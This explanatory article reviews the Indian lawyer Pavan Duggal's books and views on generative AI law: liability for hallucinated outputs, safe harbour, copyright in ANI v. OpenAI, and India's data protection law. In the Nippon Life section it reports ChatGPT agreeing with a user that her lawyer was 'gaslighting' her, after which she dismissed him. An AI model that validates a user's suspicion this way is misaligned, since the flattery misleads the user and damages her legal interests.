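# Pavan Duggal on ChatGPT, generative AI and their legal problems

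## Who is Pavan Duggal, and what are the books on ChatGPT about?

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who practises at the Supreme Court of India and writes about the law of computers, the internet and artificial intelligence. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Duggal had a book about its legal problems on sale within about three months, and several more by the end of October 2023. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. Duggal believes this software raises questions that existing law, especially Indian law, does not resolve well, and that India needs a law specifically for AI.

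The outline of Duggal's career comes mostly from Duggal. The LinkedIn profile *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, as it stood in April 2023, lists the Supreme Court practice from October 1988, the law firm Pavan Duggal Associates from January 1998 and the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, which runs conference sessions on AI regulation, from June 2018. An author page on a website for the books, also titled *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, describes the firm as having an "exclusive focus on techno-legal issues". Technology is plainly the centre of the practice, but "exclusive" is slightly overstated. A speaker's biography in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024), a conference page of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also lists corporate and biotechnology law among the firm's fields.

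Duggal also founded Cyberlaw University, which teaches through online courses, and is its honorary chancellor. Duggal has an instructor's page on Udemy, an online course marketplace. The conference biography lists 44 courses and more than 31,500 students from 174 countries. More recently, Duggal has used the title "Architect, Global AI Accountability", which heads the short biography in Outlook India's *Pavan Duggal*. The short biography in NDTV's *Pavan Duggal* uses "Senior Advocate", a rank that Indian courts confer, but Duggal's own pages use only "Advocate".

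The same pages make large claims about Duggal's standing, some of them based on strange evidence. According to the biography on the ITU page, Google's chatbot Bard lists Duggal as the top cyber lawyer in the world, while Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT place Duggal among the top ones. The line about Bard also appears in a panellist profile at ADNDRC, a centre for disputes over internet domain names. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of who the best lawyers are, largely because of the problems with generative AI that Duggal writes about. An April 2021 judgment of the Delhi High Court is stronger evidence. The court had appointed Duggal as amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the judges without representing either side, and the biography quotes the court's "deep appreciation" for the help.

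### How ChatGPT produces text, and why some of it is false

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the program receives existing text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the one that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, style and much of what people commonly write about the world. The Law Society of Scotland explains that the material fed to ChatGPT has helped it learn what "usually" comes after a word.

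To answer a question, the program runs the same calculation on it, picks one of the likely next words, adds that word to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. OpenAI also trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. The results were fluent from the start. *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society*, an early legal paper, consists mostly of text that its author generated with ChatGPT in about an hour.

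This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. On common subjects the likely sentence is usually true, because most of what people have written about them is right. On a narrow point of law, the program may have very little text to learn from, but it will still produce likely-looking words. If a lawyer asks for a supporting case, it can produce two party names, a year and a page number, because citations take that form, even when no such case exists. A false statement that a generative AI system presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. A false citation looks exactly like a real one, so a lawyer can detect it only by looking up the case. Later versions of ChatGPT can search the web before they answer, which makes hallucinations rarer but does not rule them out.

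### The two Indian statutes

Most of what Duggal says about India concerns two Acts of Parliament. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) gives legal force to electronic records and signatures, defines computer crimes and regulates online platforms. Under the "safe harbour" in section 79, an intermediary (a business that carries other people's content) is not liable for that content if it meets certain conditions, mainly taking due care and removing unlawful material after proper notice.

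The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) is India's general law on digital personal data. It requires organisations to have a person's consent, or another ground listed in the Act, before they use that person's data. It also lets people ask for their data to be corrected or erased, and provides for a board that can impose fines.

Duggal was dissatisfied with the IT Act before turning to chatbots. The biography on the ITU page includes remarks to the press on cyber security, such as that the Act is "mainly aimed at e-commerce and e-governance" and that India needs a separate cyber security law. Duggal also pointed to a worldwide trend against giving social media companies blanket exemption from liability, and said that making them more accountable would take time. The argument about ChatGPT extends one that Duggal was already making about other technologies. It counts somewhat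 in the argument's favour that Duggal didn't invent it for ChatGPT, but a lawyer who thinks nearly every new technology needs its own statute will probably think the same about the next one.

### The five titles

The ITU's website hosts a numbered list of Duggal's books, including five on generative AI and what may follow it. The list gives no publication dates, but most entries link to the book's Amazon page, and these links contain a timestamp from the search that led to the page, showing that the book was on sale by then.

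| Title | On sale by | Formats in the list |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT and Legalities* | 28 February 2023 | e-book, paperback |
| *ChatGPT and Law* | no date | hardcover |
| *GPT-4 and Law* | 21 April 2023 | one unspecified, hardcover |
| *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence* | 20 October 2023 | e-book |
| *Superintelligence and Law* | 25 October 2023 | e-book, hardcover |

There may be only four books. *ChatGPT and Law* appears only as a hardcover, directly after the e-book and paperback of *ChatGPT and Legalities*, so it could be the same work under a shorter title, though nothing confirms this. GPT-4, in the third title, is the more capable language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and "superintelligence" usually means a possible future AI far more able than people.

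An earlier ITU list, from the spring of 2023, includes *ChatGPT and Legalities* but not the book on GPT-4, which fits the order in the table. The conference biography credits Duggal with 199 books, as does *Pavan Duggal*, a page on the site of Globethics, an ethics network on whose board Duggal sits. The author page gives 200. But both ITU lists number each format separately, so the five titles above take up eight places. If the totals count formats the same way, Duggal has written far fewer distinct works.

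Catalogue records are scarce. The only one found, in the book-trade catalogue Bookwire, is for Duggal's *GPT-4 and Law* (2023), a paperback published in April 2023 at 19 dollars. The record gives no page count and lists the publisher as "Independently Published", the standard label for a self-published book. Duggal's author page also names established law publishers such as LexisNexis, so not all of Duggal's books are self-published. The ChatGPT books are among those Duggal produces more quickly. Duggal self-published *Digital Twins and Law* (2023), on computer models that mirror a physical object, as a paperback in January 2023, one month before the first ChatGPT book. Duggal's LinkedIn profile lists five books on Amazon dated between 8 May and 16 June 2021, some with co-authors, on cyber ethics, the "internet of behaviour", cyber attacks, cyber insurance and the data economy.

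Duggal had already written about AI before ChatGPT. Going by the Amazon links again, a paperback called *Artificial Intelligence Law* was on sale by September 2017, and three more titles on AI followed by the autumn of 2019. These earlier books somewhat weaken the suspicion, raised by how quickly the ChatGPT books appeared, that he was only following a fashion.

### What *GPT-4 and Law* sets out to do

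The text of the books is not openly available, and *ChatGPT and Legalities* seems to have no publisher's description. The best evidence of the early books' purpose is therefore the description of *GPT-4 and Law*, which carries Duggal's own copyright line.

Duggal begins with the rapid spread of ChatGPT and the arrival of GPT-4. He then says that no international legal framework on AI exists, and that governments have begun to adopt AI policies but are finding it hard to produce new laws. A post on the LinkedIn profile from the same month uses a stronger phrase, "complete policy vacuum on AI".

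The statement about international law was right in April 2023, if it means binding law, since the Council of Europe's treaty on AI opened for signature only in September 2024. The statement about national law was mostly right. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal and India had no AI statute, but China's binding rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-made text, images and video, had been in force since January 2023. "Complete vacuum" also leaves out the ordinary law of copyright, data protection and negligence, which applies to a new product from the day it goes on sale, whether or not the results are good.

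Others also saw a gap in the law. In *Chatgpt And The Legal Framework Around It*, a law firm's note dated the day before the first book's time code, Mansharamani (2023) reported a call in India for dedicated AI legislation.

In the rest of the description, Duggal promises to explain complicated legal issues "in layman's language" for internet users, students and programmers as well as lawyers. He says the book is "throwing up a lot of questions", and hopes that lawmakers will take notice and that new kinds of regulation will follow. The description refers only to "legal, policy and regulatory nuances" in general. It doesn't mention any particular legal problem, such as who pays when an answer is wrong, copyright or personal data, and it proposes no rule. Duggal had promised plain language before ChatGPT, offering in *Artificial Intelligence & Cyber Security Law*, a book on sale by August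 2018, to treat its subject "in a common man's language".

A book that appears five or six weeks after the product it discusses can still be useful. Its author can list the questions that users, companies and judges are about to face, and work out how a statute from 2000 might apply to a program its drafters never imagined. Clients and legislators often want such a list before any cases have been decided, and in early 2023 hardly any books provided one. Duggal calls *GPT-4 and Law* the first of its kind, which may well be true given the dates.

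Such a book could not report how courts and regulators had responded, because they mostly had not yet done so. In June 2023, a New York court fined lawyers over citations that ChatGPT had invented, and in August India's Parliament passed the DPDP Act. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 books were on sale before either event and could have discussed the Act only as a bill. The two October titles came out late enough to cover both, but the lists and catalogues don't show whether they do. Self-publishing makes it possible to release books this quickly, but it also means that no outside editor or reviewer has to approve the text.

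The biography on the ITU page calls the ChatGPT and GPT-4 books "the leading treatise", and the author page says courts and academics frequently cite Duggal's writings. There is little evidence to support either claim for these five titles. Searches found no reviews of them and no scholarly work citing them, though a dedicated citation index might list a few. Academic publishing took longer and got a different reception. *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, by Zou, Poncibò and colleagues, collects chapters by many specialists on the technology, its regulation in several jurisdictions, and fields of law such as data protection and intellectual property. Bell, a serving chief justice, called the handbook "timely and important" in *Book Review* (2025), published in an Australian law journal.

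No independent reader has reviewed Duggal's books or described their contents in print. This does not show that the books are wrong, but it means that Duggal's views on any particular question have to come from the talks, articles and interviews. *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of Brazil's federal audit court, includes one of these talks, a presentation with a slide headed "ChatGPT Legal Issues".

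## Who does Duggal say must answer when ChatGPT is wrong?

Duggal mainly holds the professional who relied on ChatGPT responsible for its errors. He says this in the slides for *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for SAI20, which brings together the G20 countries' national audit institutions, the bodies that check how governments spend public money. SAI20 held its summit in Goa from 12 to 14 June 2023, with responsible AI as one of its two priority subjects (SAI20, 2023). Duggal was therefore advising auditors about ChatGPT as it was in mid-2023.

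### The argument about audits

Duggal argues that because ChatGPT is "constantly hallucinating data", an audit done with it is likely to run into legal trouble, most of all over the audit's "authenticity". He doesn't define this word, but the most sensible reading is that an auditor who issues a report is telling readers that somebody examined the evidence and found that it supports the conclusions. If ChatGPT made up a figure, nobody examined any evidence for it, and the report is misleading even if the figure happens to be right.

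If an audit done with ChatGPT turns out to be inaccurate, Duggal expects the auditors who used it to face legal consequences and damage to their reputation and their firm's. The auditors, the firm and the audited body could all face "civil suits and criminal trials". Bias in ChatGPT's output could also lead to discrimination claims. Duggal concludes that auditors should not rely on ChatGPT for audits until it reaches a "substantially advanced level of its evolution".

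Duggal is convincing on civil liability, since a professional who signs a careless report can usually expect a claim from someone who lost money because of it. The case for criminal liability is weaker, because serious offences usually require dishonesty or knowledge, and an auditor who foolishly trusted a chatbot may have had neither. Duggal also gives no reason why the audited body should have to answer for the error, when it will often be the victim.

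The risk of bias depends on the kind of audit. A wrong total in a set of accounts doesn't discriminate against anyone, but a program that helps choose which benefit claimants to investigate easily could. Duggal mentions New York City's law on "bias audits" of hiring software, but that law is about auditing AI systems rather than using AI to carry out audits.

Duggal does allow some uses. Auditors can use ChatGPT to research the principles and legal provisions that affect an audit, and to draft the audit's parameters, meaning the list of things to check, for example in a computer network's security. "At best", Duggal says, ChatGPT is a "torchlight" in the dark. The comparison is a good one, because a torch helps people see where to look but they still have to look themselves. But it treats research as a safe use, even though the first well-known group of lawyers to get into trouble over ChatGPT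 had used it for research.

### The user, the developer and the platform

At least three parties could be liable for a false output: the professional who used it, the developer that built the model, and the platform that delivered the output. Duggal argues only for the professional's liability. For the other two, the slides contain the headings "Duty of care and due diligence for AI developers" and "Intermediary liability in the context of AI", with no text under either.

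Suppose a road agency hires a private firm to audit its bridge repairs. The auditor gives ChatGPT a contractor's invoices and asks for the total. The invoices add up to 42 million rupees, which is what the agency paid, but ChatGPT gives a made-up total of 31 million. The auditor signs a report saying that the agency paid 11 million rupees with no invoice to support it, and the agency cancels the contract.

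The auditor is in the worst position, because he or she signed the report and could have added up the invoices in an afternoon. The auditor's firm will normally have to answer for its employee's work. The contractor can also sue the audited agency for cancelling the contract without cause. Duggal's warning about audited bodies makes sense here, although the agency would then try to recover its loss from the auditor.

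A claim against OpenAI, the developer, is much harder. Under ordinary negligence law, the claimant would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The claimant might argue that the model should have used a calculator for sums, or that OpenAI knew the model often got invoices wrong and did nothing. OpenAI would reply that it warns users about mistakes and that checking the total was the auditor's job. Duggal's heading leaves open what the duty of care requires, whether a warning satisfies it, and whether the developer owes it to outsiders such as the contractor.

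If the auditor used ChatGPT on OpenAI's own website, the developer and the platform are the same company. If another company sold the auditor software with ChatGPT built in, that company is the platform, and it may have made promises about accuracy in its contract. Duggal says elsewhere in the slides that knowledge of how a firm's AI works will be spread across "tiers of AI providers". He is describing a problem for people who audit AI, but it would also make it hard for the contractor to prove whose mistake caused the loss.

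Courts have been fairly strict with companies that use chatbots to serve their own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for such invented answers. These cases are simpler than the auditor's because the company was speaking to its own customer about its own terms.

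### Can a chatbot claim safe harbour in India?

The heading on intermediary liability matters a good deal in India because the safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act covers only "third party information". If the contractor had uploaded a forged invoice, a company that merely stored it could rely on the section, provided it met the conditions. But the figure of 31 million rupees came from the model, not from a third party.

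A service can qualify if it only gives access to a system that carries other people's information. Otherwise, it must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A chatbot that composes its own answer selects the information it sends, so these conditions also seem to exclude it.

A company could still argue that it is an intermediary, because the user starts the process with a question, the answer draws on text that other people wrote, and the Act's definition includes anyone who provides "any service" with respect to another person's electronic record. This argument works best when ChatGPT repeats a document the user supplied, and seems weak when it invents a figure that was in no document. It's a pity that Duggal doesn't take a position in the slides, because Indian internet law is his specialty and the answer decides whether an injured person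 can sue anyone besides the user.

The defence also comes up outside India. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai compares recent cases in China, Germany and the United States, and lists as one recurring issue whether AI providers can escape responsibility by presenting themselves as neutral platforms.

### Courts and invented citations

The slides also have a heading for the "US lawyer ChatGPT filing case". This is evidently the New York case in which lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca cited court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers admitted on 25 May 2023 that he had used ChatGPT for the research, so the news was recent when Duggal spoke, and the judge had not yet ruled.

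Eight days after the summit ended, Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a penalty of $5,000 between them. They also had to write to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel did not ban the technology. He found "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

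According to *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Steptoe, Castel would not have punished the lawyers if they had admitted the mistake at once. Instead, they defended the fake cases for about a month and a half, and the judge found bad faith. The ruling required no new statute, and it supports Duggal's view that the professional answers for the error. It doesn't support the distinction he draws between research and the audit itself, because the lawyers were doing research and failed to look up the results.

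AI tools made for lawyers can also invent cases. ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes a later American case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which three lawyers cited eight fake cases that their firm's own AI platform had produced. The court held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify sources.

Indian courts have taken the same view, and in some respects a harsher one. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. J&K Bank*, an appeal in the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects. The National Company Law Tribunal, which hears insolvency cases, had relied on precedents made up by AI. As Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*, the Supreme Court set aside the tribunal's order and the order on appeal from it. It held that a lawyer who cites such material without verifying it commits misconduct, and that a judge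 who relies on it commits a "serious lapse". It also told the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up a committee and prescribe disciplinary action.

The judges compared fake precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands in Bhopal in 1984. They also held that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters the decision-making process. That rule goes beyond anything in Duggal's slides. If courts apply it literally, parties who did nothing wrong may have to argue their case again because of one fake citation that did not affect the result.

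A second Supreme Court judgment, *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara* of 15 October 2026, deals with who takes the blame. The other side alleged that a bundle of judgments filed for the appellants was full of AI inventions. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the lawyer who filed it tried to put the whole responsibility on the clients, and that the judges criticised this. But the judges had at first proposed making the appellants pay exemplary costs, and dropped the idea only because one appellant had died. So an Indian client can come close to paying for a filing that its lawyer should have checked, which gives some support to Duggal's warning about the audited body. The support is limited because the court didn't find that any particular judgment was AI-made, and because a litigant puts documents before a court through its lawyer,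 while an audited body doesn't write its auditor's report.

Other Indian cases fit the pattern. Tijoriwala reports in *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire* that the Bombay High Court has imposed costs over invented citations. In the example closest to auditing, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal withdrew its ruling in a case about the Buckeye Trust after discovering that the ruling relied on fictitious cases, according to ORF Middle East.

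### Suing the developer

People who tried to hold OpenAI itself responsible have had less success. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

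Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) gives the court's three grounds, each sufficient by itself. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered the harm the claim required. On the first ground, Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, had received repeated warnings, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the judge also refused to hold OpenAI strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

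This reasoning shifts responsibility towards the user, because the better the warning, the less excuse the user has for believing the output. An auditor who ignored the warnings would find it hard to blame OpenAI. The contractor in the example is in a different position from Walters, though. The agency read a signed audit report rather than a chatbot's answer with a disclaimer attached, and it believed the report and acted on it, so there was real harm.

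*Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, also calls the grounds narrow. It lists harder cases, such as those where the user doesn't know about hallucinations or the company ignores repeated warnings about a falsehood. *Walters* is also the decision of one American trial court, and Indian courts don't have to follow it.

A Chinese court reasoned similarly. Cai describes a student who sued after a chatbot gave false information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal person. It also held that a chatbot is a service whose provider is liable only for fault. The provider had given warnings and had safeguards against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm. Cai nevertheless sees courts increasingly holding providers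 responsible for managing the risk. That view is compatible with these two results, although the provider won both cases.

Wang and Musser propose a test for fault in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, which describes a brief that a New York University law clinic filed in *Walters* before the ruling. They reject Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent merely because it knew that ChatGPT hallucinates, since then nobody could ever offer such a program. They also reject OpenAI's argument that no human can check outputs in real time, since then a company could let its chatbot repeat the same false accusation for years. They would ask whether the developer could have used a safer design without ruining the product, and whether it monitored the outputs properly after release. This test is roughly what Duggal's empty heading on developers needs, and a court could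 apply it to the invoices.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* may test developers' liability in another way. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim and wanted to reopen it. According to the insurer, her lawyer told her that the settlement was final, and she then asked ChatGPT whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT agreed that he was, so she dismissed him and went to court without a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) counts 74 filings in two lawsuits, each drafted with ChatGPT's help. In its complaint, filed in Chicago on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing legal process and practising law without a licence. The insurer seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

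In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the program and, Nippon Life alleges, knew of the chats through its monitoring. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But the argument about intent would not apply to a claim that OpenAI designed the product carelessly.

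Kalish also points out that Nippon Life sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals and didn't invoke a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, though the 1917 law looks like the more natural choice. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

Duggal's approach works well for auditors because they have a licence, a reputation and usually the backing of a firm. Dela Torre had none of these, and a litigant without a lawyer may be unable to pay the costs she causes. Such cases are no longer rare: Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves. If only the user answers for the output, the other side will often bear the loss.

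### Does the advice still hold in 2026?

Duggal's advice applied only until ChatGPT became sufficiently advanced, but he didn't say how advanced it would have to be or how anyone would measure that. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the one he was discussing. They can search for a case, open the judgment, and run a calculation over a folder of invoices, which removes common causes of invented answers.

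Searches found no 2026 error rate for legal or audit work, the figure that would settle the matter. The percentages still cited are old. ORF Middle East gives hallucination rates of 33 and 48 percent for OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, but these come from a question-and-answer test and are weak evidence of how well current models read an actual set of accounts. In November 2026 Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* reported that hardly a month passes without another lawyer finding a hallucination in a court filing. This shows that the problem persists, but it isn't an error rate. The number of bad filings can rise while the models improve, because many more people use them and some use older or cheaper ones.

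A low error rate would not be enough for an auditor. If a model gets 99.8 percent of figures right and its errors are independent, the chance that all 500 figures in a report are right is 0.998^500, or about 37 percent. The report would probably contain at least one false figure, and the auditor would not know which. People may also check less carefully as errors become rarer.

The advice looks out of date as a general warning against using ChatGPT in audits. Human auditors make mistakes too, and those who refuse to let a current model read invoices or look for anomalies will probably miss things it would have found. But the advice still holds as a warning against signing what nobody has checked, and the Indian Supreme Court's rule on citations makes no exception for better models. In the bridge example, the auditor could reasonably use ChatGPT to add up the invoices, but should compare the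 total with a spreadsheet and check the invoices behind any discrepancy before accusing the contractor of anything.

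## Is Indian law as inadequate on copyright, personal data and deepfakes as Duggal says?

The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* carries an interview of 20 May 2026 in which Duggal told the news agency ANI that the IT Act is "thoroughly inadequate" for dealing with AI, and that the DPDP Act is "not at all adequate" either. He gave India credit for some work on AI, including new IT rules, but said it was not enough. He didn't go through the two Acts to show where they fail, so the claim needs testing on particular problems. Some of the relevant law is in neither Act. Copyright, for instance, has had its own statute since 1957.

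### Copyright

Duggal did not mention copyright in that interview.

Generative AI raises two separate copyright questions, whether a developer may copy protected works to train a model and who owns what the model produces. In the leading Indian case, *ANI v. OpenAI*, the news agency ANI, which interviewed Duggal, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. ANI claims that OpenAI stored its articles without a licence to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's answers reproduce substantial parts of them. The case does not concern who owns the answers.

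ANI also asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles until the case ended. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* reports that the court held 32 hearings and that three outside groups supported each side. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction. His findings are provisional and don't bind the court at trial.

Bansal began with storage. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and since 1994 Indian law has counted electronic storage as reproduction. The law firm Intepat explains in *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* that this includes temporary storage, so deleting the articles after training was no defence. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's work at least temporarily, so it needed an exception. It relied on fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research" under section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act.

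ANI objected that a commercial company cannot claim private use. Bansal replied that Parliament had limited another clause of the same section to non-commercial use, but not this one. He also held that "private" use must mean something different from "personal" use, and can include use by a company that keeps the works where no outsider can read or download them. He held that machines can now do research as well as people.

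The use also had to be fair. Bansal saw no sign that OpenAI had used the articles for anything except training, and ANI had no evidence of lost subscribers or lost sales to other media. ChatGPT gave short news summaries with a reference to ANI's website, and he did not consider these summaries a substitute for ANI's articles. He also gave weight to ChatGPT's public benefits, such as translation, education and tools for disabled people.

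The claim about ChatGPT's answers failed on the evidence. ANI's examples dated from after the models' training ended, so ChatGPT had probably looked up the articles on the web when a user asked. The answers were also not similar enough to ANI's wording, and nobody owns the facts in a news report. Bansal left the question of whether the models have memorised ANI's articles for the trial.

The public interest also counted against an injunction. Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, quotes the judge's view that an injunction would harm language models being developed in India and millions of Indian users, many of whom don't pay for ChatGPT. ANI's offer of a licence to OpenAI for $7.5 million in October 2024 also weakened its case, because it suggested that money could make up for any harm.

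The ruling is weakest on "private" use. Outsiders cannot open OpenAI's store of articles, but they cannot open a newspaper's picture archive either, and few people would call the newspaper's use of that archive private. The two lawyers the court appointed to assist it disagreed about fair dealing. According to Mondaq's *India's First GenAI Litigation and the Case for a Statutory Licensing Model*, one thought that temporary storage for training may be lawful, while the other thought that fair dealing could not apply because OpenAI is not a news agency and does not review or criticise the articles.

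ANI appealed, and two judges of the same court issued notice to OpenAI on 15 September 2026. They refused to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side, as Hindustan Times reported in *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026). ANI argues that Parliament wrote a closed list of exceptions, and that commercial copying on this scale isn't on it. It also points out that OpenAI pays the Financial Times and other publishers for news content, according to Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, and asks what those licences are for if training is free. The argument is good but not decisive, because a licence can also buy access to paywalled articles, permission to show longer extracts, or protection from a lawsuit.

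OpenAI is challenging a different part of the ruling. Bansal had held that Indian law could apply to the training because the copying began with access to the articles from India, even though it ended on American servers. In a filing of 21 November, OpenAI argued that merely accessing an article doesn't infringe copyright and that Indian law doesn't apply to training abroad. If OpenAI wins, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge foreign training in Indian courts, however "private use" is interpreted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026) reported that the next hearing was set for 5 December, and no outcome had been reported by that day.

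The ruling also differs from a government proposal. A committee led by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade had recommended a compulsory blanket licence in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. Under it, AI developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, but would have to pay royalties set under a statute. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the committee did not settle whether fair dealing already covers training.

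Bansal thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. But this is a weak argument against the committee's plan, which would replace many licences with one. The two positions differ mainly on payment. On Bansal's reading, publishers get nothing for training on freely available articles, while under the committee's plan they would get a royalty. Neither gives them a legal right to refuse, although they can try to keep a developer's crawlers off their websites.

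Ownership of outputs is less settled. The Copyright Act treats the person who "causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. Suppose a designer types a one-line request and gets a poster. She seems to have caused it to be created, but in a way so did OpenAI. Indian courts also require some skill and judgment before they protect a work. OpenAI's terms transfer any rights it has to the user, which settles ownership between the two of them, but there may be no copyright to transfer. In 2020 the Indian Copyright Office registered a picture called *Suryast* with an AI program as co-author, but a year later it sent a notice withdrawing the registration.

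Calling Indian copyright law inadequate for AI would therefore be an exaggeration. A judge could answer most of ANI's questions with provisions older than ChatGPT, and the appeal court can correct him if he was wrong. But a court cannot create a royalty scheme. If India wants to let developers train AI and also have the people whose work they use paid, Parliament will have to legislate. It could usefully settle who owns AI outputs at the same time.

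### Personal data

Duggal did not explain in detail in the May interview why he found the DPDP Act inadequate. His only specific complaint about data was about its transfer abroad.

Most of the Act is not yet in force, which is a more basic problem. The government issued the rules needed to apply it only in November 2025, and is bringing it into force in stages. The provisions on the Data Protection Board took effect at once, but the main duties, including the duty to get consent, do not apply until May 2027. Until then people mostly have to rely on section 43A of the IT Act, which provides compensation when a company's careless security exposes sensitive data. That section is little help to someone who objects to a company training a model on their data.

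Once the main duties apply, the Act should work fairly well for what people type into a chatbot. A company will have to tell users what data it wants and why, and users will be able to withdraw consent. The Act also covers processing abroad that relates to offering goods or services to people in India, so OpenAI could not avoid it just by using American servers.

The Act is much weaker on data collected from the web. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The lawyer Raghav Tankha, writing in The Wire, points to the Act's illustration of a person who reveals personal data while blogging. A developer could collect that data for training without asking, and the person would have no right under the Act to have it corrected or erased.

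Suppose a teacher puts her phone number on a public page to find pupils, and her brother posts on his own public page that she has been ill. The Act doesn't protect the phone number, because she published it herself, but it does protect the information about her illness, because she didn't publish it and her brother had no legal duty to. A developer that collects both pages would need consent, or another ground in the Act, for the information about her illness but not for the phone number. With billions of pages, it has no practical way to tell which information is protected.

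Erasure is also difficult. A company can delete the brother's post from its stored training data, but the trained model doesn't store the teacher's illness as a separate entry that can be deleted. The company can retrain the model without the post, which is expensive, or block answers about her, which leaves whatever the model has learned in place. The Act doesn't specify whether blocking is enough.

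The Act also exempts some processing for research, if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the research meets standards set in the rules. A developer might argue that commercial training is research, and Bansal's reading of "research" in the ANI case would help, although he was interpreting a different statute. The Board or a court will have to decide, though a short amendment stating how the Act applies to training would settle the matter sooner.

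### Data localisation

Duggal wants clear rules on data localisation, meaning a legal duty to keep data about Indians on servers in India. He says this data should not leave the country and then be "used against the sovereignty, security, integrity of India". Chundawat (2026) reports in *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* that he has continued to connect AI regulation with national security.

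The idea has some merit. Indian police can seize a server in Mumbai, but they usually need help from American authorities or the company to get data from one in Virginia. India has also required localisation before. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India, and in 2021 it barred Mastercard, which had not complied, from taking new Indian customers for about a year.

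The main objection is that the location of a server doesn't determine who can read what is on it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if stored abroad. If OpenAI kept its Indian users' chats in Mumbai, it could still receive such an order. Hackers can also steal data from a server in India, and smaller companies would have to pay for separate storage.

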